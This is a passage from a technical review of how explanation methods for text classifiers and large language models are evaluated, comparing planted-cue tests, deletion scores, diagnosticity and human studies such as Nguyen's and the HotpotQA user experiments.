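The first two rows differ only in how the researchers reduced the gradient for a word, which is a list of numbers, to one score. They either took its length as a vector or averaged the numbers, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel out. On BERT, taking the length gives the best method in the table, while averaging misses more than half of the cue tokens. Bastings and colleagues think this also explains why another team, which used averages, found single planted tokens only 12–13% of the time.

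For Integrated Gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from zeros to mask tokens raised precision on single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made hardly any difference. The name "Integrated Gradients" is therefore too vague to specify what passed or failed a test.

A failure on a planted cue is strong evidence against a method. The model has been shown to rely on the cue, so a map that leaves out a single decisive token is wrong about that model. A failure is harder to judge when the cue is a pair of tokens. Perfect accuracy shows that the model needs both tokens, but not that it gives them equal weight, so a map that ranks one first and the other third may be nearly right.

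Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the test doesn't measure how well a method ranks the words in an ordinary review, where many words contribute a little and no single word settles the label. Madsen and colleagues consider planted cues the most valid of the alternatives to their own test, but point out that a model may behave differently on texts without the cue. Small changes to the cue can also matter. On the LSTM, gradients multiplied by the input found every cue in the longer IMDb reviews when the cue was a single token, but their precision was only 0.35 when the token needed a context.

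The test is most relevant to faults that resemble the planted cue. Bastings and colleagues mention a real example, BERT classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Their own results come from one training run per model, on English texts with two possible labels.

### When faithfulness tests disagree

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) applies five tests to nine variants of common methods, using three datasets and three types of network, with five trained copies of each. One test measures agreement with human rationales. The table covers three of the others, for BERT classifying the sentiment of tweets.

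- **Masking:** the area under the performance curve as the researchers mask more and more of the top words, without retraining. Lower is better.
- **Confidence:** the average error when they predict the model's confidence from the saliency scores. Lower is better.
- **Consistency:** whether the scores differ more between two copies of the model when the copies' internal activations differ more. This is a correlation, so higher is better.

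| Method | Masking | Confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients multiplied by the input, length | 37.0 | 0.252 | 0.292 |
| Plain gradients, length | 39.3 | 0.255 | 0.289 |
| LIME | 42.2 | 0.232 | 0.110 |
| Occlusion (masking one word at a time) | 52.2 | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 53.0 | 0.169 | 0.259 |
| Random scores | 56.5 | 0.260 | 0.003 |

Shapley values are by far the best guide to the model's confidence, but they are hardly better than random scores at finding words whose removal hurts performance. Atanasova and colleagues expected them to do well on confidence because the method calculates its scores from changes in it. A method's result on the confidence test therefore partly reflects how it calculates its scores.

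The fifth test checks whether similar texts get similar explanations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes simpler tests that treat stable scores as a sign of faithfulness, either across versions of a model or across small changes to the text. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a method that always marked the longest word would be perfectly stable across models. Atanasova and colleagues' version is better because it requires the scores to change with the model's activations. Even in this version, random scores reached a consistency of 0.43 on film reviews with a convolutional network, higher than two of the real methods.

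Gradient-based methods had the best average score across all five tests, and the researchers recommend them. But the average includes agreement with human rationales, so a method can raise its score by producing plausible explanations.

Even two deletion tests can disagree. When Atanasova and colleagues tested masking on film reviews with BERT, only one of the nine method variants beat random scores, by 0.2 points, and LIME did much worse than random (59.0 against 49.3). In ERASER, LIME was the best method on film reviews from the same collection. Atanasova and colleagues masked up to the whole text and measured performance, whereas DeYoung and colleagues deleted at most half and measured probability. The classifiers also differed, and LIME's result varied a lot between the five copies of BERT.

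*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared the scores directly. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked LIME last of four methods and single-word deletion first. Another score, the fraction of words that must be deleted to change the model's prediction, ranked LIME first and single-word deletion last.

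To choose between such scores, they tested how often each one rates the output of a real explanation method higher than random numbers. They call this rate diagnosticity and estimated it from 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset. The table gives each score's average diagnosticity over three datasets and the number of times the model has to run for one explanation.

| Score | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
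|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Does the probability rise with importance as words are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Does deleting a more important word lower the probability more? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words to delete before the verdict changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top word change the verdict? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

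The 8.1% is so low because deleting one word rarely changes the model's prediction, so this test mostly produces ties. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which take little compute and perform best. Even comprehensiveness fails to score the real explanation higher in almost a quarter of cases, compared with half for a coin toss.

Their method assumes that a real explanation is nearly always more faithful than random numbers. They prove that the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$ if this assumption fails with a probability below $\varepsilon$, but they don't measure $\varepsilon$. It may not be small, since their set of real methods includes averaged gradients. LIME and single-word deletion also get their scores by removing words, so a deletion test may favour them whether or not it is a fair test. Researchers want to compare two real methods, which is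 harder than telling a real method from random numbers, and the scores for the cop story disagreed on that comparison.

The tests do agree on one comparison for BERT and its relatives. Scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector works better than multiplying the gradient by the input and summing the result (or averaging it, which gives the same ranking). It does better in all nine combinations of planted cue and dataset, on all three of Atanasova and colleagues' datasets in masking tests without retraining, and on all eight of Madsen and colleagues' datasets in tests with retraining, though not always by a clear margin. Because the three tests have different weaknesses, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

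For recurrent networks that classify sentiment, the tests disagree about which method is better. Gradients multiplied by the input do better than plain gradients with most planted cues and with retraining (28.4 against 3.1 on IMDb). Plain gradients do better when the input is masked without retraining the model (37.2 against 48.7 on tweets, where lower is better). The datasets differ, so the choice of test may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

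### Large language models

Recent work on large language models still tests explanations by deleting parts of the input to an already trained model. An answer of several sentences has no single class probability, so researchers have to choose what to measure after a deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from the input and tracks the probability of the original answer. On two versions of this test with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the paper's method beat a simpler use of the same scores in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the answer fixed, but scores single tokens. It applies four tests, including deletion, to six models, but it uses only seven prompts, which is too few to support a general ranking of methods.

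Another option is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does. However, the model can fill in what the researchers deleted because it remembers similar facts from its training, a problem that small classifiers hardly have. If a prompt includes a famous person's date of birth, deleting the date may leave the answer unchanged even if the model had read it from the prompt. The results also depend on how the answers are compared. Methods that match words did better when the test measured similarity of meaning than when it checked whether the new text implied the old sentence, because shared words raise the measured similarity.

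*DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the individual tokens ranked most important with whitespace. Its own method came first or second on every model and dataset. Integrated Gradients also caused large drops in accuracy on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, by picking out a few explicit terms. *DMDIntel* counts this narrow focus as a weakness because the method overlooks words that matter in context. But if accuracy falls sharply without those few terms, the model probably relied on them, and a map that highlights more words could be more plausible without being more faithful.

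Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model for every step of a test, so the objection to deletion remains unanswered for these results. Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text natural. ReAgent, one of the explanation methods described in *Probabilistic Attribution*, calculates its scores this way. A test could also replace words, but its result would then depend on the alternative chosen, such as "Good" or "Terrible" in place of "Great".

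## Studies that set automatic scores against people's judgements

Deletion tests and comparisons with human rationales are easy to run because no reader has to look at the explanations, but few researchers have tested whether explanations with better scores are also more useful to readers. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed in 2020, 32 had no standardised evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of how some examples fit human intuition. Twelve compared explanations with a ground truth, such as human annotations, and nine asked people to evaluate them, with between 1 and 25 participants each.

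Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower share. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and counted 128 papers with a human study among 18,254 on explainable AI. That is 0.7%, compared with 18% (nine of 50) in Danilevsky and colleagues' sample. The later sample covers all of explainable AI, not just language, and the papers were also counted differently. Danilevsky and colleagues read every paper in their sample, whereas Suh and colleagues read only the 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", so they missed any study that an abstract described in other words.

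The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user evaluations in one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, close to the share in the language papers.

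Many of the user studies are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most studies lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Placebo explanations look real but contain no information, like Lai and Tan's heat maps with random words.

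### Deletion scores and people's guesses

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, measured both deletion scores and human performance for the same saliency methods. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Crowdworkers saw a text with its 10 or 20 highest-scoring words highlighted and guessed how a small neural network had classified it. Five people judged each explanation, for a total of 15,300 guesses. Nguyen included many texts that the network had misclassified (38% of the film reviews) so that people could not do well just by classifying the text themselves.

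The table shows the share of words that must be deleted, in order of importance, before the network changes its verdict. Lower is better.

| Method | Words to delete, films | Correct guesses, films | Words to delete, newsgroups | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 68.4% | 52.2% | 88.8% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 altered texts | 19.7% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered texts | 6.6% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 76.1% |
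| Deleting one word at a time | 6.4% | 86.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Plain gradients | 6.4% | 85.1% | 22.3% | 79.0% |

Methods with better deletion scores generally led to more correct guesses, and on the newsgroup posts both measures rank the methods in the same order. The deletion score clearly separates real explanations from random words, and a thorough version of LIME from a quick one. It ranks the best three methods less reliably, because their differences in correct guesses are small and vary by dataset.

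For single explanations, the link is much weaker. Nguyen correlated the share of the five people who guessed correctly with a second deletion score, which is the average fall in the network's probability as the explanation's top ten words are removed. On film reviews, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the true label and the network's prediction. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16, so people tended to do slightly worse with explanations that had better scores.

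Part of the weakness comes from the measurement. With five people per explanation, the share of correct guesses is a rough estimate, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The network's confidence also weakens the correlation. More words must be deleted to change a confident verdict, which worsens the deletion score, but people find confident verdicts easier to guess. In a regression that accounted for confidence and for whether the verdict was right, better deletion scores were still associated with more correct guesses. All these factors together explained only 18% of the variation on film reviews.

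Nguyen also deliberately damaged the explanations by replacing some of the top ten words from plain gradients with random ones. Replacing eight of the ten reduced the average fall in probability from 0.26 to 0.04 and correct guesses from about 86% to 65%. This is better evidence than a correlation because only the highlights changed. It shows that the words that matter for the deletion score also help people guess.

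However, the highlights stayed visible, so people may have guessed the network's answer from words such as "hilarious" without learning how the network works. They can't do this when the important words look irrelevant. In one email from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary". The network associated these words with Christianity, and deleting a few of them was enough to change its answer. People read the email, saw that it came from an atheist group and guessed "atheism". As with Don's full stop, the map correctly showed which words mattered to the model, but people could not use it to predict the model's answer.

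### A leaderboard for explained answers

HotpotQA is a public question-answering benchmark in which a system receives a question with text from ten Wikipedia articles. It must give an answer and select the sentences that support it. Because these explanations are whole sentences rather than heat maps, readers don't have to interpret shades of red, and the correlations below may not hold for saliency. The scoring is similar, though, since HotpotQA uses F1 to compare the selected sentences with human annotations, just as ERASER does to compare highlighted words with human rationales.

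*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) shows how scoring explanations by their overlap with annotated evidence can mislead. One question asks for the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. A system correctly answered 900,000 km², and selected a sentence saying that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari Desert and another giving the area of Ghanzi itself. One of these matched one of the two annotated sentences, so the explanation got an F1 of 0.5. But a reader could not check the answer, because the sentence with the desert's area was missing. Conversely, a sentence that shows where a wrong answer came from gets an F1 of 0, because annotators marked evidence only for the right answer. Comparing heat maps with human rationales has the same limitation.

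Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested 10 real systems from the leaderboard and 5 artificial ones built from the correct answers and annotated sentences. Five crowdworkers per system, 75 in total, each judged 25 questions. For every question, they rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them understand how the system found the answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and their own mental effort. The researchers also recorded the time spent on each question.

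They criticize automatic scores for being detached from what users perceive and for merging several qualities into one number, and they criticize leaderboards for reducing everything to a single ranking.

The evidence that automatic scores are detached from human measures is that most correlations (Kendall's tau) between them were below 0.5. A tau of 0.5 means that the two agree on the order of 75% of the pairs of systems, which is better than chance but not enough to replace asking people. The human averages are noisy because they come from only five people per system, so the true correlations could be higher. But studies of other kinds of explanation also found weak agreement. For free-text explanations, Schuff and colleagues cite two studies in which the best automatic score reached correlations of only 0.29 and 0.39 with human ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align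 with User Perception?* (2026) reports weak links for counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that would have led to a different output. Combining several scores did not reliably predict people's ratings any better.

The artificial systems show the effect of combining several qualities into one number. Joint-F1, which determines the leaderboard ranking, multiplies the score for the answer by the score for the selected sentences, so it is close to zero if either score is.

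| Answers | Selected sentences | Joint-F1 | Helps judge the answer (1–7) | Helps understand the system (1–7) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Correct | All sentences in the text | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Correct | Random | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random | Correct | 0.02 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random | Random | 0.00 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |

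The last three systems have almost the same joint-F1, but they differed greatly in how useful people found them. When the answer was random and the sentences were correct, people could see from the sentences that the answer was wrong, so they rated the explanation 5.4 for judging the answer. They rated it only 2.1 for understanding the system, because the sentences had nothing to do with how the system produced the answer. A developer who looks only at joint-F1 cannot tell this system from one that is useless for both purposes.

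Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together. People's ratings of answer correctness grouped with the automatic scores for the answer, so those scores measure roughly what they should. All the ratings of the explanation fell into another group with three automatic scores, which did not include joint-F1. The analysis therefore found no automatic score that matches one particular quality of an explanation. The number of groups is uncertain, since only 4 of the 14 criteria for choosing it favoured four.

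### What a single ranking hides

Schuff and colleagues' main example of conflicting rankings is a system called S2G-large. Among the real systems, it came fourth on joint-F1 and third on usability, but last on LocA, which measures how often the answer appears in the selected sentences. The example is weaker than it looks because LocA counts only exact text matches, so the low score could come from how S2G-large formats its answers. If a system's answers and sentences are mostly right, the answers should usually appear in the sentences. Another leaderboard system with nearly the same scores for its answers and sentences had a LocA of 0.96, compared with 0.12 for S2G-large.

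The disagreement between joint-F1 and people is more convincing. The artificial system with correct answers and correct sentences has the highest possible joint-F1, but people rated eight other systems as more usable. Some of those gaps are tiny. For example, the system that selected every sentence was rated only 2.5 points higher, or a total of three steps on a seven-point scale across all the answers of five people. But joint-F1 gives the artificial system 1.00 and the system that selected every sentence 0.12, and the usability ratings don't support such a large difference.

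A single target may also become less informative over time. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, because they find ways to raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and the human ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window. As they moved the window forward, the correlation fell from moderately positive to negative. They take this as a sign of Goodhart's law and recommend periodically rechecking automatic scores against people's judgements. But the ten systems span about three years, so each window contains only a few. If later systems also had more similar scores, the correlation would fall even if nobody had aimed for joint-F1.

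### Ratings compared with performance

Most of these human measures are opinions of an explanation, which can differ from how well people work with it. Schuff and colleagues measured performance directly in their 2020 study by asking forty people to each judge whether a system's answers to 25 questions were correct. Each person saw either the output of one of three systems or the correct answers with the annotated sentences, with about ten people in each of the four conditions.

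One system was an existing model, and another, called "select and forget", first selects sentences and then answers from those alone. Schuff reports in the doctoral thesis that the existing model scored higher on joint-F1 (52.5 against 50.7). But people using "select and forget" made 9.2% more correct decisions, accepted wrong answers 9.3% less often and needed 4.2 seconds less per question.

"Select and forget" scores well on both LocA and FARM, a deletion test for sentences. To calculate FARM, the researchers remove the selected sentences and count how often the answer changes, then reduce the score if removing *unselected* sentences changes it too. Both scores ranked the systems in the same order as people's success in rejecting wrong answers. That is promising, but two unrelated rankings of three systems agree by chance one time in six, and the thesis compares many pairs of scores. The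 same researchers also designed the scores and the system, all around the idea that answers should depend on the selected sentences.

People can even prefer the system they perform worse with. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. The HotpotQA systems may be a milder case. People gave similar usability ratings to the system that selected only the correct sentences and the one that selected every sentence, but they took an average of 41 seconds per question with the first and 75 with the second. A difference in time is plausible because the full text was about 16 times as long, but five people per system is too few to be sure how large it is.

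People's confidence is also a poor warning that their guesses are wrong. For film reviews in Nguyen's experiment, people guessed the network's verdict correctly 52% of the time when random words were highlighted and over 85% of the time with the best methods, but their average confidence rose only from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5. When the ten highlighted words were random and the network had wrongly rated a review as negative, people guessed correctly only 35.5% of the time, with a confidence of 3.53. For correctly classified positive reviews, they were right 65.2% of the time but slightly less confident, at 3.42. They were probably confident in their own reading of the review, which the highlights gave them no reason to question. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how well those people could predict a model's output.

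### Ranking on several qualities at once

If a single score leaves out too much, researchers can compare systems on all the measures without averaging them. Schuff and colleagues propose using Pareto dominance, which doesn't require deciding how to weigh one measure against another, such as seconds against usability points. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the first front and share first place. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on.

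Three real systems from the HotpotQA study show how it works. For time and effort, lower is better.

| System | Usability | Seconds per question | Mental effort | Helps judge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 97.5 | 81.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Longformer | 86.7 | 42.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| SAE | 86.7 | 86.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

When the systems are compared only on usability and time, FE2H on ALBERT is the most usable and Longformer is the fastest, so both are in the first Pareto front. SAE is slower than either and no more usable, so it is in the second. A weighted average would rank either FE2H or Longformer first, depending on the weights.

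SAE joins the first front when all four measures are used. It takes less effort than Longformer, and its explanations scored 0.1 points higher than FE2H's for judging the answer. A difference that small could easily be chance when five people rated each system, but dominance ignores the size of a difference. Each added measure makes it more likely that every system is ahead of each rival on something. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that too many measures can put all systems in one front, and that developers could get into the first front by improving on a single measure.

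Their own ranking by six human measures has this problem. Eight of the 15 systems share first place, including the one with random answers and correct sentences. That system ranked first despite a usability of 20.8 because no other system was both as quick and as effortless to judge, presumably because people could see at once that its answers were wrong. Pareto ranking needs a minimum standard for each important quality, or a system can come first because its answers are so clearly wrong that people judge them quickly.

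Researchers could rank saliency methods in the same way. Of the six methods compared earlier on Atanasova and colleagues' tests of masking, confidence and consistency, only plain gradients and random scores are dominated. To choose among the other four, which include LIME and single-word masking, researchers would have to decide which test matters most for the task. None of the three tests involves people, so a ranking meant for readers would also need a measure such as how often readers catch the model's errors.
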